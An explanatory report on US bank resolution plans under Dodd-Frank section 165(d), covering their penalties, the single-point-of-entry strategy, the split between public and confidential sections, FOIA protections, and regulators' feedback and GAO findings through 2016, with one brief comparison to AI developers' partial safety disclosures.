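# Public and Confidential Sections of US Bank Resolution Plans, and What They Suggest for AI Safety Documents

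## What a bank resolution plan is and who reviews it

A resolution plan, or living will, is a large bank's description of how it could fail without a government rescue and without destabilizing the financial system. The largest banks operating in the United States have filed these plans since 2012. Two federal agencies review them: the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the central bank and supervises the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of banks that fail. Each plan has a short public section, and the rest is confidential to the two agencies. Developers of advanced AI systems also publish only part of their safety documentation, so the banks' experience may be a precedent for them.

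A large American banking group consists of a holding company, which usually does little business of its own, and the subsidiaries it owns. These include one or more insured banks, whose deposits the FDIC guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor, and other companies such as securities dealers. If the holding company fails, it can enter bankruptcy, a court process under title 11 of the US Code in which a company reorganizes or sells what it has and pays its creditors in a fixed order. An insured bank cannot enter bankruptcy. If it fails, the FDIC takes control as receiver under a different statute and usually tries to sell the business to another bank within days. Resolution means winding down or restructuring a failed financial firm by either route.

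The most important plans come from the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world financial system. The eight American G-SIBs are JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY and State Street.

### Why Congress wanted the plans

On September 15, 2008, Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with about $639 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy in New York with almost no preparation. Lehman had operated as a single global business but was legally many separate companies, and the New York parent managed the cash for most of them. Its main London subsidiary relied on money from New York to make its daily payments. That money stopped, and the subsidiary entered British insolvency proceedings the same day. Officials in other countries took over the Lehman companies there, each answering to a different set of creditors.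 The companies had shared staff and computer systems, which were now split between separate insolvency proceedings.

Derivatives made Lehman's collapse worse. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from collecting what a company owes them, but American law exempts most derivatives from that rule, so Lehman's trading partners could cancel their contracts and keep the collateral. The day after the filing, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares had fallen below their promised value of one dollar, and investors began withdrawing money from similar funds. That same day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Within three weeks, Congress had authorized $700 billion to support the financial system.

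The government had faced a choice between a chaotic bankruptcy and a bailout, and had tried both in one month. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Living Wills* lists financial stability without emergency government aid to troubled firms as one of the act's chief objectives, and describes resolution plans as a pillar of that effort. The idea is that a bank which has to plan its own bankruptcy will find the kinds of complications that made Lehman's so chaotic, and that regulators can make the bank fix them while it is still healthy.

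### Section 165(d) and its penalties

The requirement is in section 165(d) of the act, whose current text appears in PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Supervision and Prudential Standards for Nonbank Financial Companies*. Originally, bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets had to prepare plans, and the agencies' 2011 rule required them to file every year, as the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2016. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve can still apply the requirement to companies with at least $100 billion if it finds that financial stability or the company's own soundness warrants it.

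The agencies' joint rule, published in the eCFR as *Resolution Plans*, requires plans from every American G-SIB and from foreign banks with American operations and at least $250 billion in total assets worldwide. A foreign bank with only a modest New York branch may therefore have to file a plan for its American business. The filers for 2025 included the eight US G-SIBs and 56 foreign-based firms, according to the FDIC's *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*. The statute also covers nonbank financial companies supervised by the Federal Reserve, but the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, said in a speech that there are currently none (OCC, 2026).

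Both agencies must review each plan and decide whether it is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy. Congress did not define "credible" in the section. The joint rule partly clarifies the phrase by describing a deficiency as a weakness that could, alone or in combination with others, undermine the feasibility of the plan. The rule also describes an orderly resolution as one that a company can complete within a reasonable period and in a way that substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to US financial stability. The agencies must still rely heavily on judgment, since no one can observe whether a plan works until the bank fails.

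The statutory penalties can apply only if the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly determine that a plan is deficient. If one agency finds the plan inadequate and the other finds it adequate, the joint rule allows them at most to jointly identify a shortcoming, a lesser weakness that raises questions about the plan but that they do not both regard as a deficiency. If the bank has not addressed the shortcoming by its next filing, the agencies may then treat it as a deficiency. The need for agreement protects a bank from the idiosyncrasies of one regulator, but it also means that disagreement between the regulators favors the bank.

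What follows a joint finding is a ladder, and the agencies have to climb it in order:

1. They notify the company of the deficiencies in its plan.
2. The company resubmits the plan with revisions, including any changes to its business or corporate structure that would make the plan workable. The statute leaves the deadline to the agencies, and their rule sets it at 90 days unless they jointly choose another period.
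3. If the company misses the deadline or the revised plan does not cure the deficiencies, the agencies may jointly impose stricter requirements for capital, leverage or liquidity, or restrict the growth, activities or operations of the company or any subsidiary. These measures last until the company produces an adequate plan.
4. If the company has still not done so two years after those measures began, the agencies may jointly order it to divest, meaning sell or otherwise dispose of, particular assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs.

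The agencies "may" take either of the last two steps, so neither penalty is automatic. For the fourth step, the joint rule requires the agencies to find that the divestiture is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy, which the statute states only as a purpose. The rule normally gives the agencies up to 12 months to send their findings. With 90 days for resubmission and two years of restrictions, a forced sale could come more than three years after the bank first filed the defective plan, not counting the time for a second review.

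These penalties are the only direct legal force the plans have. Under Section 165(d), a plan does not bind the bankruptcy court when the bank fails, and it cannot be the basis for a private lawsuit. A bondholder who relied on a plan could not sue if events went differently.

### What a full plan contains

The bank's directors must approve the plan before it goes to the agencies. In the plan, the bank may not count on extraordinary support from any government, and it must allow for failure during the severely adverse economic conditions that the Federal Reserve writes for its annual stress tests. The bank must also identify the plan's material weaknesses and explain what it is doing about them, with a timeline.

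The core of the plan is the strategy, where the bank describes what it would do, how long each step would take and what might get in the way. The bank estimates how much capital the parent and each important subsidiary would need to absorb losses, and where that capital would come from. It does the same for liquidity, because a company can own more than it owes and still lack the cash to pay its bills when they are due. It lists its significant legal entities, with their owners and locations, and shows which ones carry out operations whose interruption would threaten the country's financial stability. It also identifies the staff, buildings, computer systems and service contracts its entities share, because a payment system is useless to a surviving subsidiary if a bankrupt sister company owns the software. Finally, it explains how and where it records its derivatives trades, which risks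 they offset and who its major trading partners are.

Much of what a plan must cover reflects the problems that arose when Lehman failed. The agencies can check at least some of what a bank submits. The joint rule entitles them to further information and to interviews with the bank's staff, and the Federal Reserve uses its power to examine banks to test whether their information systems can produce the data behind the plan.

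### The parent-only bankruptcy

Plans for an orderly bankruptcy of a group with trillions of dollars in assets usually put as little of the group as possible into bankruptcy. The US G-SIBs have adopted a "single point of entry" strategy, under which only the parent holding company enters bankruptcy and its subsidiaries keep operating.

The strategy depends on the parent and its subsidiaries having different creditors. The parent raises money from shareholders and from investors who buy its long-term bonds, and a Federal Reserve rule requires G-SIB parents to keep a minimum amount of such debt outstanding. Depositors and most trading partners deal with the subsidiaries. If the group suffers heavy losses, the parent passes its spare cash and other assets to the subsidiaries that need them, under contracts prepared in advance. Then it files for bankruptcy. Within a day or two, it asks the court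 to let it transfer the subsidiaries to a new holding company, which a trust holds for the benefit of the old parent's creditors. The subsidiaries keep operating, and over the following months the new owners sell some, shrink others and perhaps return the rest to the stock market.

A simplified example shows where the losses go. Suppose a parent has raised $70 billion from shareholders and $70 billion from bondholders. It has put $80 billion into its bank as capital and kept $60 billion in cash. The bank loses $75 billion, which leaves it with $5 billion of capital, far too little for anyone to trust it. The parent gives the bank its $60 billion in cash and files for bankruptcy. The bank now has $65 billion of capital and keeps operating. The shareholders have lost everything, the bondholders have claims worth $65 billion in place of the $70 billion they lent, and the depositors have lost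 nothing.

Real failures would be messier. The parent has to file for bankruptcy while it still has assets to give its subsidiaries, but directors who hope for a recovery have a strong reason to wait, even as cash drains out. Foreign regulators might seize local assets to protect local depositors, which would stop the group from moving those assets where they are needed. The parent's bondholders could ask the court to reverse the last-minute transfers, arguing that the assets belonged to the parent's creditors. The strategy would also fail if trading partners cancelled their derivatives, as Lehman's did, so the large dealers have signed an industry protocol that makes them wait briefly while the parent's bankruptcy gets under way. No American G-SIB has failed since the plans began, so these expectations rest on analysis, contracts and rehearsal.

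### The separate plans for insured banks

The parent-only strategy works only if the insured bank survives, and a separate set of filings covers the case where it fails. According to the OCC speech, a little over a year after Dodd-Frank passed, the FDIC issued a rule requiring insured banks above a certain size to submit plans for their own resolution under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Lawyers call these IDI plans, after "insured depository institution". They cover an FDIC receivership instead of a bankruptcy, and the Federal Reserve has no part in judging them.

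The current version of the rule, the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions with $100 Billion or More*, dates from 2024. It requires full plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and less demanding "informational filings" from those with $50 billion to $100 billion. According to a law firm's memorandum, Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), the rule covers 48 banks, 16 of them in the $50 billion to $100 billion group. The FDIC tests these plans for credibility too, under its own criteria. Several commenters on the 2024 rule urged it to stop, arguing that the standard was inherently subjective and that examiners might apply it differently from year to year.

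A single banking group may have to file both kinds of plan. JPMorgan Chase & Co., the holding company, files under section 165(d), and its main bank files with the FDIC. The section 165(d) requirement is harder to change. The FDIC can rewrite the insured-bank rule by itself, but it needs the Federal Reserve's agreement to change the section 165(d) rule, and only Congress can remove that section's duty to file or its escalating penalties.

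The filing cycles differ as well:

| Filer | Reviewer | What it files | Regular cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US G-SIBs | Both agencies | Full and targeted section 165(d) plans in turn | Every two years |
| Other banking groups in the Federal Reserve's second and third tiers of size and risk | Both agencies | Full and targeted section 165(d) plans in turn | Every three years |
| Remaining section 165(d) filers | Both agencies | Reduced section 165(d) plan | Every three years |
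| Insured banks with $100 billion or more that belong to US G-SIBs | FDIC | Full insured-bank plan | Every two years |
| Other insured banks with $100 billion or more | FDIC | Full insured-bank plan | Every three years |
| Insured banks with $50 billion to $100 billion | FDIC | Informational filing | Every three years |

A targeted plan covers capital, liquidity and how the bank would recapitalize its subsidiaries, along with any questions the agencies have chosen for that round. A reduced plan mainly reports what has changed since the last one. The G-SIBs filed targeted plans in 2021, and the rule alternates targeted and full plans, so their next submission, due by July 1, 2027, is a full one unless the agencies change the schedule. Hill said in May 2026 that he expected to discuss changes to parts of the section 165(d) process with the Federal Reserve.

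On June 25, 2026, the FDIC exempted every insured bank under its rule from the filings due in October 2026 and in 2027 while it rewrites the requirements. It announced the exemption in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026). The proposal would drop banks below $100 billion from the rule and put all the others on a three-year cycle.

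## How the 2011 rule divided the plan into public and confidential sections

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC created the public section in their joint rule of November 2011. Congress did not require one, so the agencies could amend or remove it without new legislation. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires each bank to report its plan to the two agencies and the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Carmassi and Herring (2014) note in *Corporate Structures, Transparency and Resolvability of Global Systemically Important Banks* that the act does not address whether the public should see the plan. Section 112(d)(5)(A) requires the agencies to keep confidential the data and reports that companies submit under the same title of the act.

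No international standard required a public section either. In its 2011 principles for handling failed banks, the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial regulators from the major economies, called for resolution plans but did not mention publishing them.

### What the commenters wanted

The Federal Reserve and FDIC published a proposed rule on April 22, 2011, and took comments until June 10. *Resolution Plans Required* (2011), their notice of the final rule, reports that they received 22 letters from individuals, banks and trade groups, and that confidentiality was a frequent subject. Under the proposal, a bank that wanted to keep information private had to ask for confidential treatment. Carmassi and Herring describe this as an opt-out approach in which the bank had to justify secrecy.

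The commenters wanted firmer protection, arguing that the plans would contain sensitive business information whose release would significantly harm the banks that had to file them. Their main worry was the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Most asked the agencies to treat the plans as exempt from that law, and some suggested classifying them as confidential supervisory information, the material that regulators gather while overseeing banks. Commenters also wanted procedures to prevent leaks when American regulators shared plans with foreign ones.

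The agencies' summary of the comments on confidentiality mentions no one who wanted more disclosure. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and civil rights organizations, argued for it in January 2013, after the first filings, in a letter to both agencies titled *Resolution Plans And Credit Exposure Reports Filed Under Dodd-Frank Section 165(d)* (2013).

In the final rule, the Federal Reserve and FDIC gave the banks much of what they had asked for. The agencies agreed that a plan would contain detailed proprietary information that companies do not customarily publish. They predicted that releasing it would reduce the quality and extent of the information banks gave them, and could hamper an orderly unwinding in a crisis. But they did not declare whole plans exempt from FOIA. They wrote that some of the contents were already public or "otherwise are not sensitive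 and should be made public". So they required each bank to divide its plan into a public section and a confidential section.

### The eleven required topics

The public section is an executive summary that describes the bank's business. It must cover eleven topics, to the extent that they are material to understanding the company. The table lists each topic alongside what JPMorgan Chase (2012) provided in its first filing. The counts of payment systems and supervisors come from Carmassi and Herring.

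| Topic in the rule | JPMorgan's public section, July 2012 |
|---|---|
| Names of material entities | 25 companies, with a sentence or two on each |
| Core business lines | 30, with short descriptions |
| Assets, liabilities, capital and major funding sources | Group figures from the 2011 annual report, with some figures for two insured banks |
| Derivatives and hedging | The purposes of its derivatives and the face value of the contracts |
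| Memberships in payment, clearing and settlement systems | 18 systems |
| Foreign operations | Revenue, assets and staff by region |
| Material supervisory authorities | 11 |
| Principal officers | Names and positions |
| Governance of resolution planning | A planning office under the chief financial officer, with board approval of the plan |
| Management information systems | A general account of risk and liquidity reporting |
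| Resolution strategy, at a high level | About three pages |

A "material entity" is a subsidiary or foreign office that is significant to a core business line or a critical operation. A business line is "core" if the bank believes its failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or value. An operation is "critical" if its interruption would threaten the country's financial stability. The rule gives no dollar figure for any of these terms, so a bank has considerable latitude in what it lists.

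The standard for detail is also loose. The public section should be "sufficiently detailed to allow the public to understand the business", but the information may be "high level in nature and based on publicly available information". Carmassi and Herring call this a safe harbor for any bank that does not want to disclose anything new. The agencies had recognized that some unpublished information was harmless and ought to be public, but their standard allows a bank to leave all of it out.

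These provisions were in section 8 of the 2011 rule, and a 2019 revision moved them to section 11. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists the current section as 12 CFR 243.11 in the Federal Reserve's regulations and as 12 CFR 381.11 in the FDIC's. Banks still file their plans in two parts. JPMorgan Chase (2025) describes its latest public filing as a summary of its detailed, confidential plan. The FDIC included the same division in its separate rule for insured banks, but in 2026 it proposed dropping the public section from those plans.

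### JPMorgan's first public section

The rule staggered the first filings by the size of each group's nonbank assets. Groups with at least $250 billion had to file by July 1, 2012, and the rest followed in July and December 2013. For foreign groups, only nonbank assets in the United States counted. Seven American and four foreign groups filed in the first round.

JPMorgan Chase's public section has 31 numbered pages. Neither the bank nor the agencies published a page count for the confidential section, but Carmassi and Herring cite reports that several of the 2012 plans ran to thousands of pages. If JPMorgan's had only 2,000 pages, the public part was less than 2 percent of the total. The plans soon grew longer. At a Senate hearing in July 2014, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, whether the banks' plans were credible. Yellen answered that they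 ran to "tens of thousands of pages" (Fortune 2014), and a fuller quotation in Business Insider shows that she was describing the second round of submissions. The public is missing somewhat less than these page counts suggest, because a full plan includes long inventories of items such as software.

JPMorgan began its account of strategy on page 28 by reassuring readers that it had a "fortress balance sheet" and about $379 billion in available liquidity. It then described a rescue of its businesses under Title II of Dodd-Frank, a procedure separate from bankruptcy in which the FDIC takes over a failing financial group's parent. But it acknowledged that its section 165(d) plan, which has to work in bankruptcy, did not rely on Title II powers.

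The bankruptcy strategy comes after that, in three stages:

1. The parent enters bankruptcy, and its main bank is to be restored with "intercompany balances", the money that the bank owes the parent. If the parent gives up those claims, the bank's debts fall and its capital rises. If necessary, the FDIC would take the bank into receivership and leave some of its outside creditors behind to absorb losses.
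2. If that does not raise enough capital, the group shrinks by selling business lines or any of its 25 material entities.
3. If some subsidiaries or assets cannot be saved in this way, the group sells them or winds them down under whichever insolvency law applies.

A reader of the public section learns that JPMorgan intended to confine the bankruptcy to the parent if it could, and that it expected the parent's creditors to bear losses before the bank's did. But JPMorgan left out essential quantities, such as the size of the intercompany balances and the loss they could cover. It also did not explain when the parent would file or how long each stage would take, and it did not name the subsidiaries that were "sufficiently self sustaining" to stay out of bankruptcy. The rule suggests that banks describe the range of potential purchasers, but JPMorgan wrote only that each business would have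 "multiple, diverse and not necessarily overlapping potential buyers".

The eleven public topics also leave out the weaknesses that a full plan must identify. JPMorgan could therefore tell the public that it could fail "without systemic disruption" and leave any contrary evidence in the confidential section. But after an early look at the 2012 plans, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in a speech that Carmassi and Herring quote that "we are a long way from the desired situation" in which large firms could go bankrupt without major disruption. The agencies did not correct the public sections. The FDIC said on its website that it had posted them as the companies submitted them, without editing or review.

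### How informative the early public sections were

A year after the first filings, Carmassi and Herring published what they believed to be the first in-depth study of the public sections, *Living wills and cross-border resolution of systemically important banks*. They concluded that the disclosures were too thin to support market discipline, meaning pressure from investors who charge more to lend to riskier banks. They also found that in some instances the disclosures did not even improve public understanding of the business. They had to infer the purpose of the disclosures because the agencies had been "remarkably vague" about it. A reader who expected only a general introduction to each bank might judge the disclosures less harshly.

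In a 2014 report, Carmassi and Herring describe how they checked the lists of material entities in the eleven public sections from 2012 against commercial databases, securities filings and Federal Reserve records. They looked for majority-owned subsidiaries with at least $50 billion in assets, the size at which a whole banking group then had to file a plan. Eight of the eleven groups had left out at least one such subsidiary. In total, the lists omitted 19, including seven at Citigroup and four at Bank of America.

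This test is imperfect because the rule defines materiality by a subsidiary's role, and a large subsidiary can play a minor role. Most of the missing entities were intermediate holding companies, which own other subsidiaries and may do little themselves, and Carmassi and Herring acknowledge that listing them might have been redundant. One of the 19 was Morgan Stanley's parent company, which the bank discussed throughout its filing but did not list. Some omissions still leave gaps. JPMorgan listed its credit card bank, which had about $116 billion in assets, but omitted the two holding companies above it in the chain of ownership. An intermediate holding company matters in a bankruptcy if it has issued debt or guaranteed its affiliates' debts.

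The other comparisons are harder to explain away:

- State Street reported two core business lines and JPMorgan reported 30. The groups do differ, but Carmassi and Herring suspected that they were also defining the term differently.
- Citigroup listed 16 payment and settlement systems, while another source put its memberships at 550.
- Goldman Sachs named 45 material supervisors, more than any other group, though it was not the largest or the most complicated.
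- None of the eleven gave separate financial data for more than two of its entities, and four gave none.

The rule requires a hierarchical list of material entities in the plan, showing who owns what, but the banks had left it out of their public sections. Carmassi and Herring found no stated reason for keeping it confidential. They credited Bank of America for adding one of its missing holding companies to the list in 2014, but said it was still unclear how the bank decided what was material.

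The early date partly excuses the banks. In the 2011 notice, the Federal Reserve and FDIC told them that their initial plans should draw, where practicable, on information they had already reported or published, and described those plans as a foundation for better ones. Later filings were often longer but had some of the same problems. In *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks' Living Wills?*, Bright, Glasserman and colleagues (2016) at the Treasury Department's Office of Financial Research studied the public sections that the eight US G-SIBs filed in 2014 and 2015. The 2015 versions ran from 30 to 102 pages. The researchers used these sections to try to judge how easily each bank could be wound down, by looking at the complexity of the group, the links between its subsidiaries, its foreign business, and the parent's balance sheet.

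The researchers made some progress on the first two. No bank reported a change in its number of critical operations between the two filings, and four of the eight reported the same number of material entities, so there was little sign that the banks had simplified themselves. The researchers could count the operational links between material entities, such as shared services, for five of the eight banks. JPMorgan had 140 and Wells Fargo had seven. But the researchers needed a Federal Reserve database to see how deep the corporate hierarchies went. A typical subsidiary was four to six layers below the parent, and some were as many as 20 below.

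The public sections did not contain enough information to assess the banks' foreign business or their parent companies' finances. Citigroup operated in 100 jurisdictions, but its public section named only two foreign supervisors. Bright and colleagues concluded that an outsider could not tell from the public information whether any of these banks could go through bankruptcy without extraordinary government support. They recommended a standard data format, which would at least let readers compare the banks. By the time their study appeared, the agencies had already told the banks to include more information in their public sections.

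### The law that protects the confidential section

The confidential section has no blanket exemption from FOIA. The joint rule protects it only "to the extent permitted by law". When someone requests a record under FOIA, the agency must release it unless one of the law's nine exemptions applies. The Federal Reserve and FDIC expected two of the exemptions to cover large portions of the plans:

- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that comes from outside the government and is privileged or confidential. It mainly protects the bank.
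- Exemption 8 covers material in or related to the reports that regulators use to examine and supervise financial institutions. It also protects the supervisory process itself, so it can apply to information that would be of no use to a competitor.

The bank writes and labels both sections, so it makes the first decision about what to withhold. If it wants protection under exemption 4, it files a request for confidential treatment that identifies the sensitive details and gives reasons. The agencies formally rule on exemptions only if someone requests the plan under FOIA, so the bank's division of the plan may never receive a formal ruling. If someone does request it, the agencies must determine which passages are exempt and whether they can separate out the rest and release it.

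Under FOIA, a requester who is denied records can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court, where the agency must justify the withholding and the judge decides the question afresh. If the agency decides to release something, the bank can sue to stop it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

The requester usually has the harder task, because they must argue about a document that only the other side has read. Courts have also interpreted exemption 8 broadly. Exemption 4 became easier to satisfy after *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The company need only keep the information private in practice and have given it to the government with an assurance of privacy. A 2016 amendment to FOIA helps requesters somewhat,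 because it generally requires an agency to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before it withholds anything. A bank's confidential plan still seems well protected under these tests.

### The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

The least controversial reason for keeping parts of a plan confidential is to protect trade secrets. Suppose a bank publicly named the likely buyer of its credit card business and the price it hoped to get. Employees and customers might leave, and the buyer would have a bargaining advantage if the bank had to sell in a hurry. The critics largely accept this reason. Carmassi and Herring sympathize with banks that do not want to name possible purchasers, and Americans for Financial Reform agreed that trade secrets must stay confidential and might make up a significant proportion of the plans.

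Disclosure could also cause a run, in which creditors rush to withdraw their money before others do. A full plan may distinguish between subsidiaries that the parent will support and subsidiaries that it will sell or close. Short-term lenders to the second group would have a reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Carmassi and Herring describe a similar danger in resolution itself, where creditors have reason to worry about all foreign subsidiaries once the authorities admit that they may not protect some of them. Publishing an estimate of how little cash the parent could hold before filing for bankruptcy might be worse, since lenders would try to withdraw before its cash fell to that level.

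The agencies' own main argument was that publication would make banks less candid. They offered no evidence for this in the 2011 notice, but it is plausible for some parts of a plan. If a bank expected investors and their lawyers to read its list of weaknesses, it would probably write a shorter and vaguer one. The argument is weaker for facts such as who owns a subsidiary, because the bank has to supply these whether or not they become public, and regulators can check them.

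Supporters of disclosure hope it will make creditors more demanding. If investors knew which company in the group owed them money and who would be paid first, they could charge more to lend to a bank that would be hard to wind down, which would give its managers a reason to simplify it. Americans for Financial Reform added that disclosure would be especially helpful because many people, including Dudley, doubted that regulators were making enough progress on their own. Section 165(d) only requires banks to report to regulators, so the coalition overstated the law when it claimed that the section expressly requires this transparency.

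Carmassi and Herring concede that disclosure by the banks would not be enough. Regulators in different countries had not agreed on how to handle the failure of a global bank, so even a well-informed creditor could not have worked out what a claim would be worth.

Market discipline and runs both involve creditors reacting to bad news about a bank, but they differ in how quickly the creditors can act. A ten-year bondholder cannot demand the money back early and can only sell the bond or ask for a higher rate next time, while an overnight lender can refuse to renew the loan the next day. Information about corporate structure and the ranking of claims changes slowly and is mostly useful to the bondholder. Estimates of cash needs, and of the point at which the parent would file for bankruptcy, are much more useful to a creditor deciding whether to run. This suggests that the agencies could have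 required banks to publish considerably more about their structure and the ranking of claims while keeping those estimates confidential.

The coalition's requests were mostly of the first kind. In its letter, it complained that the 2012 public sections contained "virtually no new information" beyond the banks' securities filings, citing JPMorgan as an example. A Federal Reserve study had estimated that the bank had 3,391 subsidiaries, but JPMorgan listed 25 and stated where four of them were incorporated. The coalition wanted a chart of each bank's subsidiaries, with their owners and places of incorporation. It also wanted to know how assets and liabilities were spread across countries' insolvency systems, which companies in a group had guaranteed each other's debts, and how far the bank had reused its customers' collateral for its own borrowing.

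Publishing the chart is the easiest of these disclosures to defend. Public registries around the world already hold the ownership records, but outsiders have difficulty finding and assembling them. None of the arguments for secrecy justifies withholding the chart. Publishing the collateral figures is riskier, because a high number could alarm short-term lenders during a period of stress, and the coalition accepted that some of the finer detail might reasonably stay confidential.

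## From private letters to published findings on eight banks, 2014 to April 2016

By the summer of 2014, the 11 banks that had filed first, in 2012, had submitted three rounds of plans, and the agencies had not published a judgment on any of them. The agencies' April 2013 guidance to the whole group had named five obstacles to an orderly bankruptcy. On August 5, 2014, the agencies sent each bank a letter about its own plan and summarized the results in a press release. According to Cleary Gottlieb (2014), the letters were the first feedback any of the 11 had received on its own filing.

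### The disagreement over the 2013 plans

The press release *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) covered the plans the banks filed in October 2013. The four foreign banks among the 11 were Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS. The agencies said the plans shared two weaknesses. The banks had made unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, trading partners, investors and regulators would behave, and had failed to make, or even to identify, the changes in structure and practices that would make an orderly bankruptcy more likely.

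The agencies wanted "significant progress" by July 1, 2015. They told the banks to simplify their legal structures, organize their parent companies with bankruptcy in mind, and change their derivatives contracts so that trading partners could not cancel them immediately. The banks also had to ensure that shared services would continue and that they could produce reliable information quickly. The agencies did not publicly link any weakness to a particular bank.

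The agencies also disagreed about how serious the weaknesses were. The FDIC's board found all 11 plans not credible. The Federal Reserve said only that the banks must take immediate action to become easier to resolve. The FDIC's finding had no legal effect because the law requires a joint determination. Both agencies warned that they expected to use their authority under section 165(d) if the 2015 plans did not respond to their criticisms. In a separate statement, the Federal Reserve wrote that it would expect to find such a plan "deficient", and Cleary Gottlieb noticed that it had again avoided the words "not credible". Many readers probably missed the distinction. The headline on Fortune's report that evening, Huddleston's *Fed, FDIC tell banks their bankruptcy plans 'are not credible'* (2014), attributed the FDIC's finding to both agencies.

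The disagreement seems to have been partly about fairness. In its statement, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the banks had lacked guidance on their 2013 plans and recalled that the agencies had not expected to find the initial plans deficient. Cleary Gottlieb suggested that the agencies may have disagreed over whether to fail a plan before telling the bank what was wrong with it.

Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, rejected this argument in *Credibility of the 2013 Living Wills Submitted By First Wave Filers* (2014). He replied that bankruptcy law itself provides guidance, and that many of these banks employed experts who prepared restructuring plans for other companies. He concluded that none of the plans offered a clear path through bankruptcy without unrealistic assumptions and direct or indirect public support. He expected foreign governments to stop money from leaving their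 countries in a crisis, and he complained that no bank had shown how it would borrow from private lenders once it was bankrupt. He also wanted the agencies to release more of the plans so that the market could judge whether the banks were making progress.

The Federal Reserve had the stronger argument about timing. The banks received the letters ten months after filing the plans in question and about a month after filing the next ones, so they could not use the comments until 2015. The advocacy group Better Markets argued in *Wall Street's Biggest Banks Purposefully Flunk 'Living Will' Test* (2014) that the banks were failing on purpose so that they could keep the prospect of a bailout. The lack of feedback is a simpler explanation for the poor plans, though it does not excuse assumptions as convenient as the ones Hoenig described.

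### What stayed in the 2014 letters

The agencies treated the letters as confidential supervisory information, as they do the findings of a bank examination. The banks could not publish their letters or discuss them with one another, according to the GAO, which was reviewing the process for a House committee. Several banks had the same problems, such as derivatives contracts that a trading partner could cancel, but could not compare what the agencies had told them to do.

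Some of the contents became public in April 2016, when the agencies described the earlier correspondence in a new letter to JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) wrote that in 2014 they had told the bank to write criteria for a more rational legal structure, and had warned that they might jointly find its 2015 plan not credible unless the bank made demonstrable progress. JPMorgan sent the agencies proposed elements of that plan in December 2014. In February 2015, the agencies told the bank to make conservative assumptions and to identify how its directors would act in time to carry out the plan.

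Wells Fargo was originally in a later group of filers and received its letter in November 2014. The agencies jointly identified shortcomings in its plan, but neither found a deficiency.

The secrecy of these letters mattered more once the agencies began to grade the 2015 plans, because a bank's plan could now fail if the bank had made too little progress on the points in its 2014 letter. Investors who had not seen the letter could not tell how close the plan was to failing. The banks were unsure too, and most of the ten larger companies that the GAO interviewed said that the agencies' guidance and feedback lacked specificity. One did not know what the agencies meant by a "rational and less complex legal structure". Several acknowledged that communication had improved by early 2015.

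### The fuller public sections of 2015

In the August 2014 press release, the agencies had also promised to look for ways to make future plans more transparent. They followed up in February 2015 by telling the 11 banks and Wells Fargo to add four things to their public sections, which FindKnowDo's *Federal Banking Regulators Post Public Segments of Resolution Plans* lists:

- the strategy for resolving each material entity in a way that limits harm to the financial system
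- a high-level description of what would remain of the group afterwards
- the steps the bank was taking to make an orderly bankruptcy more feasible
- more detail on each material entity, including its business, its links to the others, and a general indication of its capital and funding

The agencies posted the new public sections on July 6, 2015, five days after the filing deadline and before they had reviewed the full plans. According to the GAO, FDIC staff later compared the public sections with the February instructions and planned to use the best examples in further feedback.

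Nearly all of the nine academics and credit rating agencies the GAO interviewed had found the public sections from 2012 to 2014 uninformative. Most of those it contacted again thought the 2015 versions were better, particularly on corporate structure and on how companies in a group funded one another. They still wanted a consolidated balance sheet and a consistent format for comparing banks.

Investors showed less interest. The GAO read transcripts of investor conferences that five large filers held between August 2014 and June 2015. The companies generally did not discuss resolution plans in their presentations, and only three securities analysts asked about them. One bank prepared for more shareholder questions after publishing its longer 2015 section, but got no more than before. This casts some doubt on the theory that disclosure would lead investors to discipline the banks, although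 the public sections may still have contained too little for investors to use.

The new sections also gave the banks more room to describe their own progress. At least nine of the 11 first-wave banks reported simplifying their structure, for example by closing subsidiaries or leaving a line of business. At least ten reported work on keeping shared services running. In general, the banks stated or indicated that their plans would work within a reasonable time, without disrupting the financial system or costing taxpayers anything. None of the four additions required a bank to disclose the weaknesses that the agencies had identified in their 2014 letter to it, so a reader could not check the fixes JPMorgan reported against the ones the agencies had told it to make.

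### The GAO's recommendations

On April 12, 2016, the GAO published its report, *Regulators Have Refined Their Review Processes but Could Improve Transparency and Timeliness*. Its auditors had interviewed 25 companies that filed plans, 20 outside experts and investors, and officials at both agencies. The auditors were more concerned about the secrecy of the review process than that of the plans.

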